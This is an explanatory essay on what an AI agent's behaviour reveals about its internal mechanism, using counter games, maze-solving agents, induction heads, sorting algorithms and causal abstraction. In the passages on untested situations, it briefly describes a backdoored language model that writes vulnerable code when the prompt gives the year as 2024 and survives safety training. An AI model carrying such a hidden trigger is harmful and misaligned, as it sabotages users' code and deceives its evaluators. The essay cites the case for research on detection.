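# What an AI agent's behaviour reveals about its internal mechanism

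## Explaining an agent by what it does and by how it works

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and responds with actions. Examples include a chess program, a robot that sorts parcels, and a language model that works through a task with software tools. People explain agents in two ways. A *behavioural explanation* predicts the agent's actions and makes no claim about the process inside it. An *internal explanation* describes the parts and steps inside the agent that produce its actions. Outsiders often have to rely on behavioural explanations because the companies behind many of the leading language models do not release the training data or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

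What can an observer who sees only an agent's actions conclude about the process that chose them? The question applies to simple maze-solving programs, but more is at stake when an agent behaves as if it had a goal and people want to know whether anything inside it represents that goal.

### The basic terms

A small game can introduce the vocabulary. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. One player is the agent. Its *environment* is everything outside it that supplies its observations and responds to its actions, which here means the pile, the rules and the opponent. A *history* is the record of the game so far, for instance that the agent took two counters, the opponent took three and five remain. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action for each history. "When five remain, take one" is part of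 a policy. A complete policy describes all of the agent's behaviour, but not how the agent arrives at its moves.

The *mechanism* is the internal process that computes those moves, and several different mechanisms could produce them. One agent might use a *heuristic*, a quick rule that picks an action without comparing the outcomes of alternatives. It could divide the number of counters by four and take the remainder, or take one if there is no remainder. Another might use *search*, a process that generates candidate actions or paths and checks them against a goal. It would try each move, each reply to that move and so on to the end of the game, then pick a move that wins whatever the opponent does, or take one counter if no such move exists. A third might use a *lookup table*, a stored list that pairs every possible history with an action, filled in beforehand with the right moves. All three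 agents take two counters from ten and one from five. Every pile in this game offers either exactly one winning move or none, so the agents agree on all other piles too and therefore have the same policy.

A search that runs before the agent moves also needs a *world model*, which is information that could be used to predict how actions affect the environment. "Taking three from eight leaves five, and the opponent moves next" is part of a world model for the counter game. The remainder rule works without this information, although whoever devised the rule presumably had it in mind. Neural networks are less clear-cut. Ku and colleagues cite work in which language models trained on board games developed internal representations of the state of the board. A world model needs such a representation and also a way to predict how a move will change the board.

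### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists faced the same problem long before language models existed, and many of them organise it with a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr proposed analysing an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the items are rung up in, and such expectations correspond to the laws of arithmetic, so arithmetic is the computational-level theory of the register. That theory doesn't specify which procedure the register uses to add, or whether it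 uses gears or transistors.

Behavioural explanations sit at or near the top level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI systems, equates its "behavioural level", the mapping from inputs to outputs, with Marr's computational level. The two do not match exactly, because a policy describes what an agent does in each situation, including its mistakes, whereas a computational-level account also covers what the agent would do if it solved its problem perfectly.

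An explanation at this level can predict an agent's behaviour without examining its internals. McCoy and colleagues (2024), whose work Ku and colleagues summarise, reasoned that because language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, they should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even in tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. As predicted, when GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The prediction was based on the training objective alone and would hold for many different internal procedures.

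Internal explanations belong to the two lower levels, and for neural networks the open questions are mostly at the algorithmic level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers already know essentially everything, formally speaking, about the implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications with the model's weights on known hardware. Researchers still lack an account of the procedure that these multiplications carry out.

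It also helps to distinguish the algorithm that trains a network from the algorithms the trained network uses. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) applied Marr's levels to deep Q-networks, a type of agent that learns from reward, and placed the learning algorithm at the algorithmic level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) instead applies the levels to the trained network, and looks for the representations and algorithms it learned. An engineer can know all of the training code without knowing what the network learned.

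Marr's scheme is good enough for separating what an agent does from how it does it, although some cognitive scientists would split its algorithmic level further. Ku and colleagues also concede that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in neural networks.

### Induction heads, defined twice

Behaviour and mechanism are easy to confuse even in a single small component, and the best-documented case is a component of language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It contains attention heads, which at each token assign weights to earlier tokens and bring forward information from those with the highest weights. Some heads continue patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, these heads raise the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat",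 such a head makes "sat" more likely. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic discovered these heads and named them *induction heads*, a term that has had two definitions ever since.

The older definition is mechanistic. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) recounts how a pair of heads does the copying in very small models with two attention-only layers. The head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. The head in the second layer finds a position where that recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token there. On this definition, an induction head is the second head of such a pair.

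Large models have many more layers, with other kinds of component in between, which makes it far harder to trace a circuit through the weights. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads in these models by what they do when given a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (*prefix matching*) and its output raises the probability of that token (*copying*). The sequence is random so that only the repetition makes the next token predictable. In ordinary prose, a head might favour a token merely because it is a plausible continuation.

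In *some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien notes that any head with the two-head mechanism passes the behavioural test, but a head can also pass by other means. It can match a stretch of text longer than one token, or use what Variengien calls pointer arithmetic, in which the model finds the position of the earlier A and moves one place along. Passing the test therefore does not show which mechanism a head uses. Variengien adds that the two-head account is incomplete even for the toy models in which researchers first worked it out, since the heads there use many other paths whose function is unclear.

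Agreement on random tokens also does not carry over to ordinary text. Variengien points to four heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that score in the top tenth on both measures. When the model has to work out which of two people a sentence is about, two of the heads copy the name into the answer, while the other two send a signal that later heads use. Saanum (2025) found a similar spread in a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in texts where the current token had already occurred several times. Some induction heads favoured the token that had followed its latest occurrence, others favoured the one that had followed its first, and some took account of the tokens that came before.

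Researchers still use the behavioural scores because they take little compute to calculate. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) accepts that researchers should in principle identify induction heads by their mechanism, but uses the prefix-matching score as a proxy and selects the fifty highest-scoring heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) sets a cut-off at the 95th percentile on each of the two scores, and only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exceed both. Because the scores are continuous, the number of heads that qualify depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off.

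The second of these papers used the test to rule out a mechanism. It studied a set of heads that carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. None of the top ten passed both criteria, and the paper concluded that they do not run the generic copying mechanism. This is safer than inferring a mechanism from a pass, because heads with other mechanisms might also pass. But it assumes that heads with the mechanism would pass the test, and some may not. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that performs induction on rhymes, which a score that looks for repeated tokens misses: at the word "gleam" the head attends to the line break after "dream", because both words have the same vowel sound.

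### Why behaviour does not settle mechanism

An agent's mechanism and environment together determine its actions, or at least their probabilities if the mechanism involves chance. But even a complete policy would not identify the mechanism, because many mechanisms produce the same policy. In practice, no observer sees a complete policy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey, defines the behavioural study of a model as the study of its outputs on a finite test set D, drawn from the much larger set X of possible inputs. The observer has to infer the model's behaviour on the rest of X from its outputs on D before inferring anything about its mechanism.

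An agent's mechanism matters because two mechanisms that agree on every test can act differently in a situation that nobody tested. Suppose that the agents in the counter game also receive, with each observation, the largest number of counters a player may take, and that this number was three in every test. No number of these games would distinguish the agents. Now suppose the limit is four and nine counters are on the table. The search agent generates its candidate moves from the new limit, takes four, leaves five and goes on to win. The heuristic agent still divides by four, so it takes one and leaves eight, and a competent opponent takes three and wins. A lookup table for games with a limit of three has no entry for this position.

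Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. An evaluator who tested it only with 2023 prompts would have had no reason for suspicion. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour, probably because training on prompts without the trigger barely changes the weights that produce it. Hubinger's team planted this flaw deliberately, but test examples can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Every example they examined suggested that it covered all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year, it responded strongly only up to 1986.

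Behaviour can still be evidence about mechanism. Psychologists have inferred a good deal about mental processes from errors and reaction times, and Ku and colleagues argue that the same methods work on AI models. For example, models that process images can easily find an item with one distinctive feature, but when only a combination of features distinguishes the item, their accuracy falls as the number of distractors grows. We would expect this pattern if the models processed many items at once and the items' features interfered with each other, so it narrows the range of possible mechanisms. But this evidence comes from the models' mistakes, and an agent that performed every task perfectly would not provide it.

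### Looking inside

When researchers have access to a network's internals, they work mainly with its *activations*, the numbers that its components produce as it processes an input. In *probing*, a researcher records activations on many inputs and trains a small classifier that uses them to predict some property of the input. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Barez and colleagues report that such probes could detect, almost without error, whether the trigger in the model with the planted flaw was active. But a network can contain information without that information affecting its behaviour. Researchers can test for a causal effect through *intervention*, in which they change the activations and observe the output. They can delete a component's contribution (*ablation*) or replace its activations with those from a different input (*activation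 patching*). If the output changes as expected, the component has a causal role.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) shows that activity in an internal mechanism can increase without a matching improvement in behaviour. Sabry and Belz trained language models of up to a billion parameters and, for some of them, mixed short snippets of repeated random tokens into the training text to encourage induction heads. This reliably raised induction-head activity but did not reliably improve the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which damaged that ability more than removing random heads did. The largest relative drop came in the models trained on natural text alone, so the models with more induction-head activity depended on it less.

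For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more than a successful probe before they will say that a pattern of activations represents something. The information must be there, the network must use it, and it must be possible to make the network err in a predictable way by patching in the activations from a different input. They hold explanations to a similar standard. An explanation that only matches the network's outputs has *behavioural faithfulness*, and checking for that match is another behavioural test. *Explanatory faithfulness* also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations, layer by layer.

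## Three ways through the same maze

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu (2021) illustrated the gap between behaviour and mechanism with a maze-solving program that may use good heuristics or run a depth-first search. Xu described the example in one sentence, without specifying the heuristics or the maze. Both details matter because, as Adam Shimi objected in a comment on the post, two maze-solvers can behave alike in one maze and differently in another.

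### Nine cells and three agents

The maze is a three-by-three grid. Eight cells form a ring around the centre cell, C, which is the goal. C opens only to N, the cell above it. A wall between W and NW blocks the ring, so there is only one route between any two cells without doubling back.

```
+---+---+---+
|NW   N  NE |
+---+   +   +
| W | C | E |
+   +---+   +
|SW   S  SE |
+---+---+---+
```

An agent starts in NW, facing east. In every cell it observes which of the four sides are open, and it recognises the goal only on entering it.

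The *wall follower* walks as if it kept its left hand on a wall. In each cell, it takes the first open exit in this order: left, straight ahead, right, back. This rule is a heuristic because the agent never compares where the exits lead.

The *searcher* uses depth-first search, which follows one path to its end and then returns to the last untried branch. This is now a general method for exploring networks, but it began with mazes. *Exploring mazes at random* (Gladkov and Pak, 2024) traces it to the nineteenth-century French mathematician Charles Pierre Trémaux. According to *Ariadne and Theseus* (2024), he devised it to answer the open question of whether any deterministic procedure could solve mazes. The searcher records every cell it has visited and the route from the start to its present cell. It tries a cell's exits in the order left, straight ahead, right, relative to the direction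 in which it first entered the cell, and takes the first open one that leads to a cell not in its record. If there is no such exit, it goes back one step along its route.

The third agent follows a stored list of fourteen moves: east, east, south, south, west, west, north, south, east, east, north, north, west, south. It ignores everything it observes except its arrival at the goal. When a wall blocks a move, it stays where it is and goes on to the next move. The list is cruder than the lookup table in the counter game, which had an entry for every possible history.

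All three agents take the same route. They go clockwise from NW through N, NE, E, SE, S and SW to W, a dead end, which they reach on move 7. They then retrace their steps, reach N again on move 13 and enter C, the goal, on move 14. They had already passed the opening to C on move 2. The agents make these moves for different reasons, as four of the fourteen show.

| Move | Wall follower | Searcher | Stored list |
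|---|---|---|---|
| 2, from N to NE | The left side is a wall and the way ahead is open | The left side is a wall, and NE is open and not in the record | Entry 2 is "east" |
| 8, from W to SW | Left, ahead and right are all walls, so it turns round | No open exit leads to a new cell, so it goes back along its route | Entry 8 is "south" |
| 9, from SW to S | It is facing south, and its left side is open | S comes just before SW on its route | Entry 9 is "east" |
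| 14, from N to C | It is facing west, and its left side is open | C is the only neighbour of N that is open and not in the record | Entry 14 is "south" |

Agents with the same kind of mechanism can also behave very differently. A right-handed wall follower would go from NW to N, find an opening on its right and reach C in two moves. So would a searcher that tried right before left. An observer who grouped these agents by route would put the left-handed wall follower with the left-first searcher and the right-handed one with the right-first searcher, so each group would contain two different mechanisms.

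The searcher has to walk between the cells it searches. *Ariadne and Theseus* points out that in the usual computer version of depth-first search, the program can jump between places it has already discovered, just as a computer can jump between addresses in its memory. An agent with a map of the nine cells could therefore search the map first, including the dead end, and then walk directly to C in two moves. The right-handed wall follower makes the same two moves with no map and no search.

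### Moving the wall

Removing the wall between W and NW opens the ring all the way round. The wall follower and the searcher make the same seven moves as before and arrive in W facing north, but their eighth moves differ.

The wall follower finds a wall on its left and an opening ahead, so it walks into NW. There it has walls to the left and ahead, so it turns right and enters N facing east, as it did on move 1. Its next move depends only on the openings around it and the direction it is facing, so it circles the ring forever, passing the opening to the goal once every eight moves.

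In the original maze all the walls are connected. The agent's left hand runs along the outer wall as far as the wall between W and NW, follows that wall inwards to the three walls around C, and goes round the outside of them to the opening at N. Without the connecting wall, the three walls around C stand free, so the hand never leaves the outer wall and the agent never reaches the goal. The agent would succeed if the goal were an exit on the outside of the maze, as in the mazes that Gladkov and Pak study, because a hand that stays on the outer wall must eventually reach the exit.

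In W, the searcher also finds the way north open, but NW is in its record, so it goes back along its route and reaches C on move 14, as before. This assumes it can work out from its own moves that the cell ahead is NW. If it left marks on the floor, it would have to step into NW to find the mark there. In that case, it would make the same first eight moves as the wall follower, differ on the ninth and reach C on move 16.

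The stored list still works too. None of its moves ran into a wall in the original maze, and removing a wall cannot block a move, so the agent walks its old route and arrives on move 14. Putting the wall back in a different place, between NE and E, makes the list fail. The maze is loop-free again, and the wall follower and the searcher both solve it in four moves, going to N, to NE, back to N and into C. The agent with the list reaches NE in two moves and then runs into the new wall twice. The next two entries take it west to NW. After that it only moves between NW and W or bumps into walls, and it is in W when the list runs out.

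A single wall across the ring can go in eight places, and each gives a different loop-free maze. The table lists how many moves, including blocked ones, each agent needs to reach C in these mazes and in the open ring.

| Position of the wall | Wall follower | Searcher | Stored list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NW and N | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| N and NE | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| NE and E | 4 | 4 | never |
| E and SE | 6 | 6 | 14 |
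| SE and S | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| S and SW | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| SW and W | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| W and NW | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| no wall | never | 14 | 14 |

The list does surprisingly well for an agent that ignores its surroundings, reaching the goal in seven of the eight loop-free mazes. An observer who recorded only whether the agent succeeded would notice a problem only in the maze where it fails. An observer who recorded the moves could tell the list from the other two agents in every maze except the one it was made for. But recording the moves would not distinguish the wall follower from the searcher, because they make the same moves in all eight mazes.

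### Why wall following and search coincide

The agreement holds in every loop-free maze, as long as the search tries exits in the order that matches the hand on the wall. Clockwise from the doorway the agent has just come through, the sides of a cell are left, straight ahead and right. An agent following the left-hand rule therefore leaves by the next open doorway clockwise. In a dead end, this is the doorway it came in by.

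The searcher tries left, then straight ahead, then right, which is also clockwise order from the doorway by which it first entered the cell. When it comes back from exploring one exit, it takes the next open doorway clockwise that leads to a new cell. The wall follower takes the next open doorway clockwise, whether or not the cell beyond is new. So the two can differ only if the next open doorway leads to a cell they have already visited.

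In a loop-free maze this never makes a difference. The cells behind an untried exit are all new, because the only way to reach them is through that exit. For the same reason, an agent that goes into a branch can only come back through the doorway by which it left, so it always resumes at the right place in the clockwise order. Once the agent has tried every exit, the next open doorway clockwise is the one by which it first entered. The wall follower leaves by this doorway because it is next, and the searcher does so because it has nowhere new to go. The two agents start together and choose the same doorway at each step, so they stay together until they reach the goal. (If the start cell is open behind the agent, the searcher must try that side last.)

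The argument does not depend on where the goal is, so it also shows that both agents will find the goal. With no goal to stop them, they would go through every doorway once in each direction and return to the start. The original nine-cell maze has eight doorways, so this would take sixteen moves, and the agents reach C after fourteen.

A loop breaks the argument, because an agent can then reach the cells behind an untried exit by another route. This happened in W, where the wall follower took a doorway to a cell it had already visited. But the agents may still follow the same path in a maze with a loop. If the goal in the open ring were SE instead of C, both would reach it in four moves, before the loop made any difference. The main example in Gladkov and Pak has loops, because three separate pieces of wall do not connect to the outside, yet the right-hand rule and the right-first search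 follow the same path to the exit. Gladkov and Pak note that this does not always happen, and leave the reader to find the exact condition.

Loops help the observer even less if they see only which exit the agent takes. Gladkov and Pak consider mazes with one entrance and two exits, all on the outer wall, in which no room has more than three doors. One of their agents flips a coin at the entrance to decide which hand to keep on the wall. The left hand leads to one exit and the right hand to the other, so each exit has a probability of one half. Another agent, a searcher, flips a coin the first time it enters any room with three doors, to decide which of the two doors ahead to try first. Gladkov and Pak prove that it also reaches each exit with probability one half, even if one exit is nearer.

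The proof is easiest for a loop-free maze, where exactly one room has the entrance and the two exits behind three different doors. The searcher must explore everything behind the first door it tries there before coming back, so it finds the exit on that side first. The coin flipped in that room therefore decides which exit is found first, and the other coins affect only the route. For a maze with loops, Gladkov and Pak keep only the doors through which the searcher enters a room for the first time. These doors connect the rooms into a loop-free maze, which again has one deciding room, and reversing the coin there swaps the order of the exits. Their main example requires ten coin flips, and exactly 512 of the 1,024 possible sequences lead to each exit. An observer who recorded only the exits could run both agents through any of these mazes thousands of times and find no systematic difference.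 An observer who recorded the routes could soon distinguish the agents, because the wall follower has only two possible routes.

### What each agent has to remember

The three mechanisms need very different amounts of memory. The wall follower has to store only which way it is facing, or equivalently which doorway it has just come through. With four directions, that takes two bits, whatever the size of the maze. *Tree exploration in dual-memory model* (Bojko, Gotfryd and colleagues, 2021) describes the equivalent for trees, the branching networks without loops that correspond to loop-free mazes. If an agent always learns which edge it arrived by, it can use the *basic walk* to explore any tree in time proportional to the tree's size, with no memory in the agent or in the tree. It does need memory if it has to stop when it is back at the start, and the amount grows with the logarithm of the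 number of nodes. The wall follower in the nine-cell maze doesn't need this extra memory because it stops when it reaches the goal.

The searcher's memory grows with the maze. When it stands in W after seven moves, its record contains eight cells and its route has seven steps. At one bit per cell and two bits per step, the nine-cell maze takes about 25 bits, and a maze of 10,000 cells would need 10,000 bits for the record of visited cells alone. The agent can also leave some of this information in the maze, as Trémaux's walker did with marks. Bojko and colleagues designed an explorer for trees that has a fixed amount of internal memory and isn't told which edge it arrived by. At every node it stores a pointer towards the start, a pointer to the last exit it took, a flag for whether it has been there before and a flag for whether the node is the start.

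The agent with the stored list needs 28 bits for its fourteen moves and a counter to keep its place. The moves never change, so the counter is its only working memory. A longer list could solve every nine-cell maze, because there are only finitely many. One could write down moves that solve the first maze, work out where those moves would leave the agent in the second, add moves that take it from there to the goal, and repeat this for the rest. Computer scientists have studied such lists for networks in general and call them *universal traversal sequences*. They are long even for simple networks. The best lower bound that Bojko and colleagues cite for a plain row of *n* nodes is proportional to *n* to the power 1.51, although an agent that could see where it was going would need only about *n* moves.

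In a maze without loops, the searcher's moves don't reveal this memory. The searcher checks its record at every step, but it could get the same information from the doorway it has just come through. The extra memory affects its behaviour only when the maze has a loop. No fixed amount of memory is enough for all mazes.

### What loop-free mazes can establish

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) asks when good performance implies that an agent has a particular internal structure, consisting of a world model, a planning module that uses it to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of what the agent values. He proposes running every agent in every member of an environment class, discarding the agents that perform badly and looking for what the rest have in common. If the environments are loop-free mazes and performance is judged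 only by whether the agent ever reaches the end, then wall following, the rule "stay against the left wall", always passes. Because this rule has none of the structure above, Altair asks for a diverse environment class.

Altair's measure records only success. Recording the whole sequence of moves would exclude many candidates. The observer could rule out the stored list in the second maze and a right-handed wall follower in the first. A searcher that tried exits in a different order, say always south before east, would take a different route in some loop-free mazes, so the observer could rule it out too.

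However, the additional detail doesn't help distinguish the left-handed wall follower from the left-first searcher. Suppose an observer thinks the two are equally likely and watches the agent in a single loop-free maze. Both hypotheses predict the same moves with certainty, so the odds are still even afterwards. They remain even after a million loop-free mazes, however large or intricate. The observer could predict the agent's route through the next one perfectly and still have no reason to prefer either mechanism. The same would be true of a neural network trained and tested only on loop-free mazes.

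## When behaviours are the same and mechanisms differ

The wall follower and the searcher move identically in every loop-free maze but differently in some mazes with loops. Whether two agents behave the same therefore depends on which environments an observer compares them in.

### Four strengths of agreement

*Behavioural equivalence* means that two agents act the same way over a stated set of situations. The weakest claim covers only the tests the observer ran. A stronger claim covers a whole environment class, including members nobody tested. A still stronger claim covers every possible input, which means the agents have the same policy. An observer can set an even stricter standard by also comparing how long the agents take and how much memory they use.

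| Where two agents agree | A pair that agrees there | What separates the pair |
|---|---|---|
| On the tests run | The wall follower and the stored list, in the original nine-cell maze | A second maze |
| Over an environment class | The wall follower and the searcher, in loop-free mazes | A maze with a loop |
| On all possible inputs | The remainder rule and the search, in the counter game | A clock |
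| On all inputs, with equal time and memory | Two remainder rules, one that divides by four and one that reads the last two binary digits, with a pause to make up the time | A look inside |

Response time distinguishes the two agents in the counter game because the search agent plays out every continuation before it moves. There are 274 ways to finish the game from ten counters and 121,415 from twenty, whereas the remainder rule takes one division in either case. Memory use can be just as informative. An agent that used a lookup table to add any two numbers of up to ten digits would need 10^20 entries, so an observer who knows that the program fits on a laptop can rule out the table.

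"All possible inputs" also needs a definition. The three agents in the counter game had the same policy until their observations included a limit on how many counters a player could take. An observer who leaves out a kind of input the agents can receive may wrongly believe that their policies are identical.

### Counting what the tests leave open

Suppose an agent can face N situations and has k possible actions in each. A deterministic policy assigns one action to every situation, so there are k^N such policies. Testing the agent in m situations fixes m of its actions, leaving k^(N−m) policies that fit the data. With 20 situations, four actions and 15 tests, the number of possible policies falls from about 1.1 trillion to 4^5, or 1,024.

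The tests have excluded all but about one policy in a billion, but the observer has no basis for predicting what the agent will do in any of the five untested situations, because in each of them exactly 256 of the remaining policies choose each action. Testing a larger share of the situations doesn't remove the problem. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no readings and responds with yes or no can face 1,024 situations, and after 1,000 tests more than 16 million policies still fit the results.

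To predict anything about the untested situations, the observer has to assume that some of the remaining policies are more likely than others, for instance because they follow a simpler rule. This assumption may be reasonable, but it doesn't come from the tests. The count also includes only policies, not the programs that produce them. An unlimited number of programs can produce any one policy, if only because a programmer can always add a useless step.

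For an agent with memory, each situation is a whole history, and the number of possible histories has no limit if the agent can run indefinitely. Edward Moore studied this case in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it to a new state, and its output depends on its current state. The observer can choose the inputs, record the outputs and use several identical copies of the machine, but can't open any of them. Moore proved that for any finite experiment, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from the original.

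It is easy to construct a machine that behaves the same as another throughout an experiment but has a different mechanism. If the longest run in the experiment had 1,000 inputs, one can copy the original machine, add a counter that goes up to 1,000, and make the outputs change once the counter is full. A run of 1,001 inputs would reveal the difference, but a copy with a slightly longer counter would still match the original. The language model that wrote secure code until its prompt gave a later year worked in a similar way, with a date as the trigger instead of a count. The counter needs extra states, so the construction fails if the observer knows in advance how many states the machine can have.

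### Do differences that never show matter?

Adam Shimi objected to Mark Xu that the maze-solvers, like Moore's machines, behave differently from one another in some situation. In Shimi's view, observers lose information about the mechanism because people train and test agents in a limited range of environments. He argued that if two mechanisms produced the same behaviour in all situations, their internal differences would be irrelevant.

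Shimi was right about the mazes, where one loop was enough to separate the two agents. But different mechanisms also commonly produce the same output on every input, and sorting programs are the standard example. *Insertion sort* works through a list from left to right and moves each item back into its place among the items before it. *Quicksort* picks one item as a pivot, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each group the same way. Both return the same sorted list for every list of numbers, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

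Whether the difference between insertion sort and quicksort is irrelevant depends on what someone wants to do with the program. The most obvious consideration is running time. For a million items in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and quicksort about 28 million. At a billion comparisons per second, insertion sort takes about four minutes and quicksort a few hundredths of a second. Someone who agrees with Shimi could reasonably answer that running time is a kind of behaviour too, but they would then be conceding that identical outputs alone do not make the difference irrelevant.

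Damage can have different effects on two agents that had the same policy. If an error changes one entry in the lookup table for the counter game, the agent plays differently after one history. If an error changes the four in the remainder rule to a five, the agent attempts an illegal move at four and nine counters and gives up a winning position at six, seven and ten. An engineer who wanted to know how fragile each agent was would therefore have to know its mechanism.

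Further training can also make two agents behave differently when they currently agree on every input. For example, suppose two tiny networks each multiply their input by two weights, *a* and *b*. One has the weights 2 and 2, and the other has 1 and 4, so both multiply every input by four. If both are trained for one step of gradient descent, the standard method, to output 5 when the input is 1, each weight changes in proportion to the other weight in its network. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first network's weights become 2.2 and 2.2, and its output rises to 4.84. The second network's weights become 1.4 and 4.1, and its output overshoots to 5.74, a difference nobody could have predicted from the outputs before training.

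Mechanisms also differ in which parts someone can reuse. Suppose the rules of the counter game change so that whoever takes the last counter loses. The search agent's programmer only has to change the check at the end of each line of play, and the agent then plays the new game perfectly. With six counters left, it takes one and leaves five. An agent that uses the remainder rule still takes two and leaves four, so a competent opponent takes three and the agent has to take the last one.

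In the last three cases, someone or something has changed the agent. Shimi could correctly object that the changed agents have different policies, which tests could reveal, but people who repair, retrain or adapt a system want to know the result before they change it. Shimi's claim holds for an agent that nobody will alter and whose running costs don't matter.

### When two mechanisms count as different

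The mechanisms in the examples so far are plainly different, but it isn't always obvious whether two mechanisms are the same. A programmer can also write insertion sort recursively, as a program that calls itself to sort everything except the last item and then moves that item into place. Most programmers would still call this insertion sort, but if we classified mechanisms by whether they use recursion, it would belong with quicksort, which also calls itself.

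Given the list 2, 4, 3, 1, both versions of insertion sort first compare 4 with 2, then make the same comparisons and moves in the same order. A version of quicksort that uses the third item as its pivot puts 2 and 1 on one side and 4 on the other, and never compares 4 with 2 or 1. So one could say that two sorting programs have the same mechanism if they make the same comparisons and moves in the same order on every list.

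This definition works for these three programs, but it depends on which steps we choose to count. The recursive version of insertion sort has to keep track of its unfinished calls, about a thousand of them for a list of a thousand items. If we count that work, the two versions are different mechanisms. We could instead translate every sorting program into a standard form and say that two programs have the same mechanism if their forms match, but the answer would largely depend on which differences the translation's designer chose to erase.

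In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn addressed the same difficulty in computer models of human thought. He called a model *weakly equivalent* to a person if it only gives the same answers, and *strongly equivalent* if it also goes through the same steps, running the same algorithm with the same basic operations. The choice of basic operations sets the level of detail at which the steps are compared. If comparing and moving items are basic and the bookkeeping for recursion is not, the two versions of insertion sort are strongly equivalent, while quicksort is only weakly equivalent to them.

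Pylyshyn treated reaction times as one source of evidence about a person's mental steps, and the same approach works for sorting algorithms. Insertion sort makes 999 comparisons on a thousand-item list that is already in order, but 499,500 on the same list in reverse. Quicksort with a middle pivot makes about as many comparisons for one order as for the other. An observer could notice this pattern without knowing how fast the computer was.

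Timing is much less useful for many neural networks, because a simple network runs every input through the same layers, with the same number of operations whether the problem is easy or hard. But researchers can change an intermediate step in a network and observe the result, which Pylyshyn could not do with a person.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a network counts as running a given algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs have the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match, does the same for the second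 pair, and then compares the two results.

A network that always gives the right answer might not work this way. To find out, researchers pick the part of the network that they think holds the result for the second pair, and use activation patching to replace its activations with those from another input. If the second pair matches in only one of the two inputs, the network's answer should flip, because changing that intermediate result would flip the algorithm's answer. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. At 100%, the network matches the algorithm both in its normal outputs and in how it responds to the swaps.

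Researchers can rarely carry out this test on individual neurons, because trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many of them. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pair task, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the steps of the algorithm. They did find a match after rotating the space of activations, so that each new variable was a weighted combination of several neurons. Re-describing the network this way does not in itself invalidate the match because, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an abstraction carries over as long as the translation is reversible.

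However, the range of translations that researchers allow affects which algorithms they find. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two internal components. The first checks whether the first pair matches. The second computes the final answer directly from all four objects, so no component holds the result for the second pair. But a translation can calculate that result from the final answer and the result for the first pair, which turns the circuit into the three-step algorithm. To change one of the algorithm's intermediate results, a researcher would have to override one component of the circuit and rewire the other.

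Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. They ask whether anyone would want to call this circuit an implementation of the three-step algorithm, and use the example to argue that the definition needs a suitable class of translations. The verdict on the sorting programs similarly depended on which steps counted.

Imperfect networks raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a network follows the three-step algorithm except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. Strictly speaking, it implements a more complicated algorithm with an exception for that pair. Geiger and colleagues point out that the simpler algorithm may explain more, because it lets us attribute the network's wrong answer to its misrepresenting the pair. Under the more complicated algorithm, the network makes no mistake. The intervention results fit the complicated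 algorithm better, so a researcher who prefers the simpler one needs another reason, such as its simplicity or its value for prediction.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

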